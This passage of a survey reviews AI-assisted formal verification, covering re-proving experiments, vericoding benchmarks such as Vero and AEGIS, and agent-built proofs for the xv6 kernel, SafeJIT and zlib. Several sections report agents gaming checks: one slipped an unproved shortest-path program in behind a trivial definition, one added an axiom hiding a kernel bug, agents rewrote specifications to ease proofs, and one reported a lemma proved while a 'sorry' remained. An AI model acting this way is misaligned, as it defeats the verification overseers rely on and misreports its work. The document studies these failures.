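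Yang and colleagues instead disguised the programs without changing what they do. Their system still succeeded in more than 73% of cases, and the best earlier system in less than 50%. This suggests that their system does not depend much on recognising familiar code, although the test covers only Rust programs verified with Verus.

Zhou and colleagues ran the strongest check for memorized proofs. They tested RAIN on 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts, compared with 89.8% on the older CoqStoq theorems. If RAIN had mostly been recalling old proofs, its success rate should have been lower on Parcas.

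The comparison is imperfect because RAIN could read the source code of the libraries that Parcas uses, which it could not do in the main experiment, and because the Parcas theorems may be easier. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have learned general patterns of proof from other projects. This matters less for the forecasts because general patterns, unlike memorised proofs, would also help with new software.

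No comparable test exists for Aria. Iris has been public since 2015, so familiarity with it may explain part of Aria's perfect score. The RAIN result makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the progress since 2025, but it does not show that Aria would prove every lemma in a library it had never seen.

### What people had already done

Even a model that had memorized none of the deleted proofs would have an easier task than the people who first wrote them. Those people had to choose the definitions, work out which statements were true and divide the main theorems into manageable lemmas. A re-proving experiment gives the AI the results of that work.

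Kan and colleagues' own results suggest that dividing a proof into smaller lemmas makes each one easier for Aria to prove. The three parts of Iris that Aria proved in Lean have 72 lemmas there, but only 49 in Rocq. Aria proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on its first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas. The whole job was not much faster in Lean, where it took just under two hours, than in Rocq, where it took just over two. Differences between Lean and Rocq may also have affected these results.

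The AI also has an advantage because every statement it is given has a proof. An engineer working on a new system has no such guarantee, and may spend days on a lemma before discovering that it is false or that an invariant is too weak. About half of the 140,000 proof goals in seL4's history are missing from the current version, many because people changed or abandoned them, so an experiment on the finished proofs includes none of these goals.

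The experiments with Aria and RAIN left the supporting lemmas in place. Researchers could make the test harder by deleting these too, leaving only the main theorem and the definitions. The AI would then have to find the invariants and intermediate steps itself, as the seL4 team did.

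## Benchmarks in which AI writes both program and proof

In most of the benchmarks below, the AI starts from a specification and writes both the program and its proof, which Tegmark calls vericoding. In a re-proving experiment, the AI also starts with a finished program and lemmas that people have already proved. Vericoding is closer to the work Kleppmann expects AI to do, because the AI has to find the invariants itself. Unlike Aria and RAIN, it can also choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

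### A complete task

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contains an example short enough to show in full, a Dafny method that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. As a benchmark task, the AI would receive only the first two lines, which name the input and output and state the postcondition:

```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
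{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The proof follows the same steps as the one for the division program. The main calculation is that *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so each pass of the loop preserves the second invariant. Dafny's solver does this algebra without help, so the AI contributes only the two lines of the proof that begin with "invariant".

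The AI could also drop the loop and return *n*(*n* + 1)/2 directly. It would then need no invariant, because the program and the postcondition would be the same formula. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A benchmark for vericoding* that specifications in earlier benchmarks sometimes repeat the algorithm in this way.

### Scores on single functions

In most of the early benchmarks, people wrote the programs. DafnyBench has 782 Dafny programs with specifications, and the AI fills in the invariants and other hints. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68% when the benchmark came out, and the 96% that Tegmark cited in 2025 is for the same kind of task. VerifiedCogen, which JetBrains Research published in 2025, has 223 tasks for Verus and other tools, and Bursuc and colleagues also class it as a test of proving existing code. In *VerifyThisBench* (2025), models write the specification, the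 program and the proof together, and the leading models of the time generally did poorly.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Verus and Lean from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. They deleted any existing programs and proofs, and used language models to translate many of the specifications from one language to another. A model is given a specification and must fill in the missing program and proof. A script checks for known ways of cheating, the verifier checks the result, and the model is shown any errors before it tries again, usually up to five attempts in all. The success rates, which Tegmark reported, ranged from 82% in Dafny to 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver automatically proves much of what an AI must prove itself in Lean, but the tasks also differed. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks in the experiments,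 4,006 came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version.

Eight months later, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. With the original procedure and its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. When Yao let the model reason before answering, draw on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty.

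The extra calls mattered most on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, of the kind used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after ten calls, 20 after twenty, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty. An evaluation that stopped at twenty calls would have greatly underestimated the model's ability on these tasks. The choice of model also mattered, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 11 with the same tools and fifty calls.

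The 95.0% is not directly comparable with the original 27%, because Yao left out the parts of the benchmark whose specifications came from informal text or partly from code scraped from GitHub. On the 423 tasks he kept, the nine models in the 2025 study had together solved about 31%, so the improvement is still very large.

Verina and CLEVER, two smaller Lean benchmarks from 2025, originally required models to write specifications as well as programs and proofs. Yao's agent, which received the specifications, wrote correct programs and proofs for 96.3% of Verina's 189 tasks. In October 2026 *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* reported results for EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services that uses Anthropic's model Fable 5. One agent can start others to pursue different lemmas or strategies, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. For every Verina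 task, EasyProver either proved the program correct or proved that it violates its specification. Its task was easier than that of Yao's agent in one respect, because the programs were already written.

| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Invariants and hints | 68% at release | 96% in 2025 |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | Program and proof | 31% by nine models together, 2025 | 95.0% by one model, May 2026 |
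| Verina | Program and proof | 25.4% by nine models together, 2025 | 96.3% by one model, May 2026 |
| Verina | Proof only | 4.9% proved, 2025 | 100% settled, Oct. 2026 |
| CLEVER | Proof only | 54.0% proved, 2026 | 79.0% settled, Oct. 2026 |
| NTP4VC | Proof only | 3.0% proved, 2026 | 99.5% settled, Oct. 2026 |

The CLEVER figure covers the 143 of 161 tasks that work with a recent version of Lean. NTP4VC is a set of 600 proof obligations of the kind that verification tools generate from annotated programs. EasyProver proved 588 of them and refuted nine. The Amazon team did not test Fable 5 with ordinary Lean tools, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the model rather than the harness.

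### Harder tasks from competitive programming

With so little left to measure on these benchmarks, the Amazon team built a harder one, AEGIS, out of exercises from the programming website LeetCode. The process needs no expert to write proofs or specifications:

1. An AI writes a solution in Rust, which must pass the exercise's tests.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean. The team keeps the program only if both versions give the same outputs. Of 2,356 exercises, 2,045 passed these two steps.
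3. Another AI writes statements about the Lean program, for example that it always returns the right answer or never fails.
4. EasyProver has 30 minutes to prove each statement, and it may not change the program or the statement.

These programs are short, but the translation preserves details that a textbook version leaves out. In the Dafny example above, *s* can grow without limit. A Rust program that stores the sum in 32 bits can hold it only up to *n* = 92,681, so a proof must either limit *n* or show what happens beyond that point. The prover also has to show that the program never reads past the end of a list and follow every change to its data.

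EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%. The rate was 66.7% for exercises that LeetCode rates easy and 37.6% for hard ones. It was 84.1% for statements about special cases such as an empty list, and 31.0% for a category the team calls explicit contracts. Some of the 943 statements that EasyProver left unresolved may be impossible to prove, because an AI wrote them and the team's automatic search for counterexamples cannot test every kind of statement.

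### Functions that call one another

A program with several functions is harder to verify than the same functions separately, because the proof of one function relies on the specifications of the others. Suppose a second Dafny method calls `SumN` to calculate an average. To verify that method, Dafny uses only the postcondition of `SumN`, not its code. If the postcondition guaranteed only that *s* is not negative, `SumN` would still pass verification, but nobody could prove the average correct.

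Xu, Li and colleagues (2026, first published September 2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, found that models' success with single functions did not carry over to programs of two to five functions that pass data to one another. The models wrote the Dafny specifications but not the programs, and the specifications had to be strong enough for the whole program to pass.

It is less clear how well these results apply to real software. *Re:Form* (2025), which introduced the DafnyComp benchmark, combined single-function problems at random and had Claude 4 assemble each combination into a program with a chain of calls. Programmers normally divide a program into parts whose purposes are easy to state, whereas a random chain may need unnatural specifications. The models tested are also old by now.

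### Vero: 43 repositories

The most informative test of larger programs dates from August 2026. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. They chose 13 projects written in Dafny, Verus or Rocq and 30 Python projects, and turned each into a Lean project in stages:

1. AI agents listed the definitions in the original, selected a part of it and planned the Lean files.
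2. Other agents translated the code file by file.
3. The Python projects had no formal specifications, so an agent proposed properties in plain language, based on the documentation and tests. People chose which ones to keep, and the agent wrote them in Lean.
4. Automated checks and an AI reviewer looked for mistakes.

A person had to approve each stage before the next one began. The finished benchmark has 743 functions for the agents to write and 2,705 properties to prove. Ye and colleagues illustrate such a property with a small bank ledger, in which a new account must have a balance of zero. The originals of the 13 verified projects are public, so a model may be able to reuse the ideas behind those proofs, but no Lean versions were available to copy.

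In proof-only mode, the agent receives a reference program and proves its properties. In code-and-proof mode, it receives only the function names and types, the supporting definitions and the properties, and writes both the program and the proofs. Each run lasts up to 90 minutes. Ye and colleagues count a repository as solved only if the agent proves every property. If one property is unproved, the program may still have the bugs that property was meant to exclude, and when the agent wrote the program, the proof may be missing because the program is wrong. A partial score would also reward agents for proving the easy properties.

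| Agent | Solved in code-and-proof mode | Solved in proof-only mode | Cost per solved repository (code and proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | $106 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 | $464 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 | $317 |

The costs include failed runs, although Ye and colleagues had to estimate the cost of the many runs that reached the time limit. Which model is cheaper depends on the unit. Sonnet 5 was the cheapest per proved property, at $0.50 compared with $1.21 for GPT-5.5 with extra-high effort, but GPT-5.5 was cheaper per solved repository by a factor of three.

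The best agent proved 87.3% of all properties in code-and-proof mode but completed only 63% of the repositories. It completed 20 of the 30 Python projects and 7 of the 13 from verification languages. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent in either mode.

On one of the ten, a smart contract for a piggy bank, every agent proved the same 17 of 23 properties and failed on the other six. The 17 each concern a single call, such as the rule that only the owner can break the bank. The six are harder because they concern all the states that any sequence of transactions can reach, so an agent must find an invariant that every transaction preserves, much as the seL4 team had to do for its kernel.

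Agents can sometimes find such invariants. GPT-5.5 proved all 79 properties of a contract that records deposits in a tree of hashes, including the main invariant, which it had failed to prove in an earlier round of tests. It wrote 99 supporting lemmas and about 6,000 lines of proof. Almost all the completed repositories use lemmas that each help prove several properties. Weaker agents tended not to attempt most of the difficult properties.

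The gap between the agents was partly due to speed. Opus 4.8 left 1,095 properties unproved in code-and-proof mode and had not attempted 1,074 of them. It had typically written about 195 lines of proof after half an hour, while GPT-5.5 wrote more than 800 within two minutes. Opus might therefore have done considerably better with a longer time limit.

### Easier programs and false proofs

In code-and-proof mode, agents sometimes avoided a hard proof by writing a worse program. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but difficult to reason about, and in proof-only mode every agent proved only 12 of the 19 properties. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four agents proved all 19 by writing a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. This program is correct but too slow for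 practical use, since 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments.

GPT-5.5 did something similar with a library for sorted lists. The original finds an item by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be. GPT-5.5 searched the list from the beginning instead and proved all 49 properties, compared with 24 for the original method. The specifications do not mention speed, so neither substitution is cheating. A company would have to specify speed, or test for it, before relying on an agent to write both the program and the proof.

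Real cheating was harder to detect. While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent had to write a function to find the length of the shortest path through a network. It defined the function as "the answer that satisfies the specification", which made the proofs trivial but left the computer nothing to run. It then used a Lean feature to run an ordinary shortest-path program in place of the definition. The program gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks the researchers generated, but nobody had proved anything about it. The harness now rejects any submission that uses this feature in the program.

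Ye and colleagues rejected some proofs only because they relied on too large a trusted base. For a library that encodes data as text, they rejected GPT-5.5's proofs of 28 of the 53 properties because the proofs used a command that checks all possible cases with compiled code instead of Lean's kernel. A team willing to trust Lean's compiler could have accepted them.

### What the scores say about industrial code

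Scores on single functions have risen rapidly, so Vero's 27 of 43 may not be a lasting limit. The benchmarks' lack of similarity to industrial code is a more serious limitation, because higher scores will not correct it.

Most of the programs are small. The projects behind Vero average about 2,900 lines of source code, but GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of program and more than 1,000 lines of proof per repository. If effort grows faster than size, as Heiser expects, the cost of a Vero repository is weak evidence of what a kernel such as seL4 would cost.

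Companies also have a great deal of old code that they cannot easily replace. Vero's agents either write new Lean programs or prove things about clean Lean translations. The Rust programs in AEGIS are more realistic because they use machine arithmetic and change data in place, but an AI had just written them, and the Amazon team excluded programs with hash tables, closures or state that persists between calls. NTP4VC is closer to industrial work, and EasyProver's near-perfect score on it is good evidence that AI can take over many routine proof obligations. However, somebody must annotate a program before a tool can generate these obligations, and a benchmark of separate obligations does not measure that work. Vero also has no tasks that require repairing a proof after the code changes, and it has hardly any concurrent programs.

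Every Vero task comes with its specification and a division into functions. People spent several hours to a few days preparing and reviewing this material for each repository, plus about $60 on computing. The agents then had at most 90 minutes. The human time included choosing the projects and checking the translations, so it doesn't measure the time needed to write specifications alone, but most of the human work came before the proving began.

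The ready-made specifications were often wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In these, the translation had lost a requirement or the original had been incomplete. In 2025 the company Harmonic tested its own prover on Verina's 189 tasks. The prover settled 183 and proved 160 of them, so it must have refuted the other 23. In those 23, about one task in eight, the benchmark's program did not meet the benchmark's specification.

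Ye and colleagues dealt with this problem more systematically. They let agents submit a proof that a property is impossible to satisfy, that two properties contradict each other, or that the reference program violates a property. People then checked each submission against the original project. This exposed 38 faulty properties in 9 of the 43 repositories, and the team corrected them all before the final tests. Human reviewers had missed one contradiction in which one property required a decoder to accept the character "=" as padding and another required the decoder to reject it.

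Proofs of this kind reveal specifications that are too strong or contradictory but not ones that are too weak, so Ye and colleagues still relied on people to read the properties and judge whether any were missing.

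## An operating-system kernel and a JIT engine verified by AI agents

Benchmarks supply the specifications, but anyone who verifies a new system has to write both the specifications and the proofs. Two projects from late 2026 did this with the help of AI agents and kept unusually good records of the effort.

The larger project concerns xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. It runs processes on several processor cores and has its own file system and drivers for a disk and a console. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that they verified its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days by directing Claude Code agents. They first published the work in September 2026, but the figures below come from their October revision, which also covers several programs that run on the kernel.

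### What the xv6 theorems cover

The proof covers the compiled kernel, which is 8,725 RISC-V instructions long, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It uses a formal processor model that RISC-V International has adopted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

The kernel theorem applies to a machine that starts switched off, with one specific kernel binary and disk image. The kernel's invariants hold in every possible execution from that state, whatever order the eight cores, devices and interrupts act in and however often the power fails. No user program can therefore corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent after a crash.

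Another theorem covers only what appears on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of error messages. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the only correct result is "again". The theorem covers `echo`, `cat`, `grep`, `sync` and various ways of combining them. It also covers `seccomp`, a command that runs an unverified program under restrictions. That program can print anything, so after `seccomp` the console may show anything until the next restart. If a user overwrites the file containing the command shell, all guarantees about the console are lost, even after a restart, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

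Both theorems restrict what the system may do without requiring it to do anything. A kernel that never printed a character would satisfy the console theorem, so the authors point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see the expected output. They did not prove that every process keeps making progress, or that one process cannot leak data to another. The verified kernel still halts deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in its table of files in use.

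### What remains trusted

Anyone who relies on the result has to trust Rocq's proof checker, the processor model and the tool that translates it into Rocq, a Python script that copies the kernel binary into Rocq, and the command that lists the proof's axioms. They also have to trust the paper's own models of memory, devices and power.

A reader can understand the console theorem without reading most of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but must read the 4,627 lines of definitions it depends on, not counting the processor model and the binary data. Those lines are about 0.3% of the development, but they are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel's source code.

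Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their models with 77 short programs, which they ran on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, such as different initial values in some registers, but two were serious. The disk model carried out requests in the order it received them, but the emulated disk could reorder them. In the memory model, every write was immediately visible to every core, which is not true of real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected both models and had to revise the proofs, which Rocq had accepted even though the models described a simpler machine than the one xv6 runs on.

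### How the proof handles several cores

When several cores run at once, their steps can be ordered in an enormous number of ways. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid checking each ordering by using concurrent separation logic, in which a proof can own a piece of memory. They build on Iris, the Rocq library whose lemmas Aria re-proved.

Suppose a function takes a lock, adds 1 to a shared counter and releases the lock. While the lock is free, the lock's invariant owns the counter. When the function takes the lock, its proof receives ownership of the counter and doesn't have to account for other cores changing it. Releasing the lock returns ownership to the invariant. A general theorem about the logic guarantees that proofs written separately in this way remain valid when all the cores run together.

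The method also exposes locking mistakes. One function in xv6 changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock. Its proof could not be completed because the ownership it needed belonged to a different lock.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, which silently stopped searching when it reached a line longer than its buffer. One kernel bug let a program execute leftover instructions from an earlier program. Another crashed the kernel after a user created too many links to the same file. The work also exposed a bug in the official processor model, which allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted. An agent porting the finished proof from Rocq to Lean found a bug in the tool that translates the processor model into Lean.

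### What people did and what the agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich devised the overall method, designed the main abstractions and stopped agents that were making no progress. The agents wrote the proofs and helped with the intermediate specifications. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was an instruction to finish the proof of a particular function. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the long prompts mostly to settle design questions. The prompts totaled 160,091 words, about three times the length of the paper.

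The agents were bad at finding abstractions. At first they described every file-system function in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them define files, directories and the file-system tree as separate concepts.

The agents were also weak at reasoning about concurrency. People had to work out which invariants should own which memory and when ownership should pass from one function to another. Once people had made these decisions, the agents did the proofs well. Invariants were also the largest part of the work on seL4's kernel proof. On xv6, the agents did most of the work of showing that the kernel preserves its invariants, but finding those invariants still depended heavily on experts.

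If a goal was too vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to it. The authors then discarded the work and gave a new agent a more precise goal based on what had gone wrong. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each. In another case, an agent missed a bug in xv6, changed the code and added an axiom that concealed the problem.

Adding agents sometimes helped. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for the disk cache proof and kept finding new flaws. The researchers then asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the new plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the original agent completed the proof in roughly two hours.

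The most worrying incident involved a theorem that Rocq had accepted. Near the end of the project, the authors asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished, and it replied that crash safety was not. The crash-safety theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about data that a crash might damage. An agent had recorded this in a design document, among many irrelevant details, but neither author had read that far.

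Early in the project, agents also changed specifications to make proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting each function's specification, machine code and proof in separate files and making clear which files an agent could edit. Mistakes in intermediate specifications can waste days, but they are less dangerous than mistakes in the final theorem because proofs based on incompatible specifications cannot be combined.

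The agents did nearly all the proof writing, but they needed about 59 prompts a day from two people who understood both the kernel and the logic. This is far from the full automation that Kleppmann expects within a few years.

### Cost and upkeep

The surviving records show 6,058 human prompts and 2,153 hours of agent running time, including long waits for Rocq. Because up to eight sessions ran at once, at least one agent was active for 1,272 hours of clock time. About 9% of the session records are missing, so the actual numbers of prompts and hours were somewhat higher. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000. Several large virtual machines were also rented, at a price the paper does not give.

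The upkeep figures are the most detailed yet for a verified system of this size. A proof about a binary is unusually sensitive to changes, since even a small edit to the source code can move functions to new addresses throughout the kernel. During the project the authors updated the proofs to a new version of xv6 26 times, and they have timings for 25 of these updates:

| Change | Agent time |
|---|---|
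| Median kernel update | 35 minutes |
| Cheapest kernel update | 2 minutes |
| Most expensive kernel update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 kernel updates together | 39.5 hours |
| Processor model: bug fix, along with other revisions | 10.9 hours |
| Processor model: different treatment of axioms | 1.7 hours |
| Processor model: separate labels for reading instructions and data | 0.8 hours |

The median kernel update took two prompts and changed 2,822 lines of specifications and proofs. The 25 updates together took 1.8% of the project's agent time. The one that took the most work added a check to the C code, so the agents had to change a specification as well as addresses.

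Making repairs of this kind easy is a real advance, because few human engineers would agree to fix thousands of lines after every recompilation. But most of the changes were mechanical, closer to seL4's small optimisations than to the new features that took its team a person-year or more. Changes to what the proofs had to establish were much harder. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that revising existing specifications took longer than any other part of developing the proof, because each revision spread to many files. They also say that writing new proofs was easier for agents than restructuring old ones.

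Checking the whole development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The Lean version is about half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check. An agent produced it with far less supervision than the original needed, which suggests that translating a finished proof is now much easier than devising one.

### SafeJIT

Ebner, a researcher at Microsoft, used parts of the xv6 work to verify an engine with a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Web browsers use JIT compilers to run JavaScript quickly. For example, if an addition has involved only small integers, the compiler produces fast code for integers, preceded by a check (a guard) that the next values are integers too. If the check fails, the engine goes back to interpreting the program step by step. The compiler also removes checks that appear redundant,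 and if it removes one that was needed, an attacker may be able to corrupt the browser's memory.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with such a compiler, in versions for RISC-V and x86-64 processors. It has 6,476 lines of C, including its own C library, and supports only a subset of JavaScript. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and about 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks, with Ebner as the only researcher.

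The theorem states that the compiled engine never crashes, whatever JavaScript program, command-line options and files it receives. More exactly, in a model of a Linux process, the engine never executes an illegal instruction, accesses memory it has no permission to use, makes a malformed request to the operating system or, on RISC-V, runs newly written code without first clearing old instructions from the processor's cache. An engine that computed wrong results or ran forever would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also allows writing the wrong data to memory that the process may use, but stronger invariants inside the proof rule out the kind of memory corruption that attackers exploit.

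Proving even this much is difficult, because the machine code that the JIT compiler produces doesn't exist until someone runs a program. The proof must cover every piece of code that it could ever produce, and it does so in two stages:

1. The agents wrote a model of the JIT compiler in Lean and proved that, for every valid function and every record of the types seen so far, the code it generates is safe.
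2. They then proved that the compiler in the binary writes exactly the same code as the model.

Before proving anything about the model, they also tested it by replaying compilations from the real engine and comparing the results. Ebner found that this exposed most mistakes in the model within seconds.

As with xv6, the trusted base excludes the C compiler. It includes the processor models, Lean's proof checker, a separate checker for solver results, the model of Linux, and a script that extracts the x86-64 program from its file.

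The weak point was the model of Linux, which Claude had written along with the proofs. Claude had at first left out the cache of old instructions and assumed that Linux would never assign very high memory addresses. The proof therefore succeeded even though the engine ignored failures to clear the cache and could have shortened a high address to one that pointed somewhere else. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. The agents corrected the model of Linux, which made the old proofs fail, and then had to fix the engine. Ebner concludes that projects should routinely have an agent that did not write the trusted base attack it.

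| | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 6,657 lines | 6,476 lines |
| Formal development | 1.6 million lines | 485,000 lines |
| People | 2 | 1 |
| Calendar days | 102 | 29 |
| Human prompts | 6,058 | 182 |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 71 million |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Price given | Under $3,000, plus rented machines | None |

Model requests for SafeJIT took 196 hours in total. This is not comparable to the 2,153 hours for xv6, which include the time agents spent waiting for the proof checker.

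Ebner's 182 prompts totaled only about 17,000 characters, and 68 of them merely encouraged the agent to continue, but a few others were decisive. On the fifth day Ebner noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, and about 28,000 lines of proof had to be converted to it. Later Ebner suggested that the x86-64 agent write all the specifications first and then divide the proofs among other agents, which finished that version within three days. A person without training in proof probably would not have given either instruction.

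Ebner argues that AI has made the length of a proof much less important than its difficulty. The Lean development is about 75 times as long as the C code, which would be impractical for people to write, but much of it consists of easy, repetitive steps. Ebner had to monitor checking time, as the xv6 team did, and building several versions at once strained even a 128-core machine. A person still has to check the final theorem, its axioms and the trusted base. An agent once reported a lemma as proved when it still contained a "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof.

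The evidence for SafeJIT is weaker than for xv6, whose proofs are public. Ebner plans to release the engine and its proofs but had not done so when the paper appeared, so nobody else could recheck them. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the paper from the project's records, at Ebner's direction.

### The price per line compared with seL4

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on xv6 on each of the 102 days, they spent 204 person-days:

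204 person-days ÷ 6,657 lines ≈ 0.031 person-days per line.

The usual figure for seL4 is 0.51, about 16.5 times as much. Some of the differences between the projects change this factor in ways that are easy to calculate:

| Calculation | seL4's effort per line ÷ xv6's |
|---|---|
| All 20 person-years for seL4, 204 person-days for xv6 | 16.5 |
| The same, with xv6 also at 220 working days a year | 27 |
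| Only the 11 person-years specific to seL4 | 9 |
| The seL4 team's estimate of 6 person-years for a similar new kernel | 5 |
| All 20 person-years for seL4, with xv6's computing at assumed token prices | 9 |

The factor of 27 corrects for weekends and holidays, which the seL4 figure leaves out. Neither author recorded their hours, so the real factor could be higher if either had other duties.

The factors of 9 and 5 in the next two rows leave out the tools that the seL4 team built. They are probably too low, because the 102 days on xv6 included building a new framework. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich had Iris and a ready-made processor model, and their plan for the file-system proof followed earlier research. None of this existed in 2009. A team working by hand in 2026 could use it too and would presumably need less than 20 person-years. If better methods alone had halved the work, AI would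 account for a factor of about 8 instead of 16.5.

The last row corrects for subscription prices. At $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million for input the provider had already stored and $25 per million for output, the recorded tokens would cost about $104,000, or about 35 times the maximum subscription bill. Stored input would account for more than four-fifths of that cost. At the seL4 project's costs in 2014, $104,000 would have paid for about 160 person-days. Adding these to the 204 person-days lowers the factor to about 9. Using today's higher salaries would make the correction smaller, and including the cost of the rented machines would make it larger.

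The difference in what the teams proved is harder to quantify. The seL4 proof shows that the C code conforms to a full description of what the kernel does. The final xv6 theorems make a narrower claim about behaviour, covering only the kernel's invariants and the console output of a few commands, which by itself would make the factor of 16.5 too high. But the xv6 proof applies to the binary and includes several cores, interrupts at any moment, devices that write to memory, and recovery from power failures, whereas the original seL4 proof covered a single core and stopped at the C code. The 204 person-days also included work on proofs about the user programs, whose code is not among the 6,657 lines. On balance, the xv6 proof's greater scope probably means that 16.5 understates the fall in effort.

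The choice of kernel affects the factor in both directions. xv6 is a teaching kernel and does not have to be fast. A production kernel has more optimisations and must support more hardware, so verifying it would probably take more work per line, which would lower the factor. However, xv6 was not designed for verification, and the verified version differs little from the original apart from bug fixes, so the proof had to deal with code that a verification team might have simplified.

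Other people should expect a smaller factor, because both authors are experts. Kaashoek is one of the creators of xv6, and both have been publishing research on verified file systems since 2015. The seL4 team was also expert, so the authors' skill matters less when comparing the two kernels than when predicting whether a company could repeat the result. Ebner's success is some evidence that other people can use the method, but Ebner also knew enough to notice when an agent had chosen the wrong logic.

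The two kernels differ on almost every point of the checklist for a fair comparison. It is still hard to dispute that human effort per line fell sharply, since even the comparison least favourable to xv6 shows a drop by a factor of 5. How much of that drop is due to AI is unknown, because no comparable team has verified xv6 by hand with the same tools.

The same calculation for SafeJIT gives 29 ÷ 6,476, or about 0.0045 person-days per line, roughly 110 times less than for seL4. Most of the gap between this factor and xv6's 16.5 probably comes from SafeJIT's weaker theorem and the work Ebner could reuse. A forecaster who used the factor of 110 to measure the fall in verification effort would be comparing a proof that a program does not crash with a proof that it does what its specification requires.

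## Case reports on libraries, compilers and security software

Most other reports from 2026 are less well documented than those on xv6 and SafeJIT, but they cover a wider range of software, including compression libraries, cryptography, compilers and a blockchain. They also describe more of what went wrong, including defects in code whose proofs had succeeded.

### zlib in Lean

zlib is a C library for compressing data without losing any of it, and countless programs use it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. De Moura describes four steps:

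1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, including DEFLATE, the algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests.
3. Claude proved the most important properties as theorems.
4. Claude began a faster version, along with a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one. This work was unfinished in February.

The main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

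decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB.

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Lean can reason about a repeating function only if the function is sure to stop. Programmers often guarantee this by giving the function "fuel", a counter that goes down with each step and stops the function at zero. The proof must then show that the fuel lasts until the work is done, and Claude limited the data to a size for which it could prove this. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

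By June the theorem no longer had this limit. In the version on slides from Lean, the user sets a maximum output size for the decompressor, and the theorem holds whenever the original data fits within it. This condition is more natural, because a program that opens files from strangers needs such a maximum anyway to stop a tiny malicious file from expanding until it fills the computer's memory.

The theorem covers only data that the Lean compressor produced. A compressor and decompressor that merely copied their input would also satisfy it, so the evidence that the Lean version can read real zlib files comes from the tests. The theorem also doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file.

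Kiran, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested that question by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. She removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried almost 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but found two other bugs.

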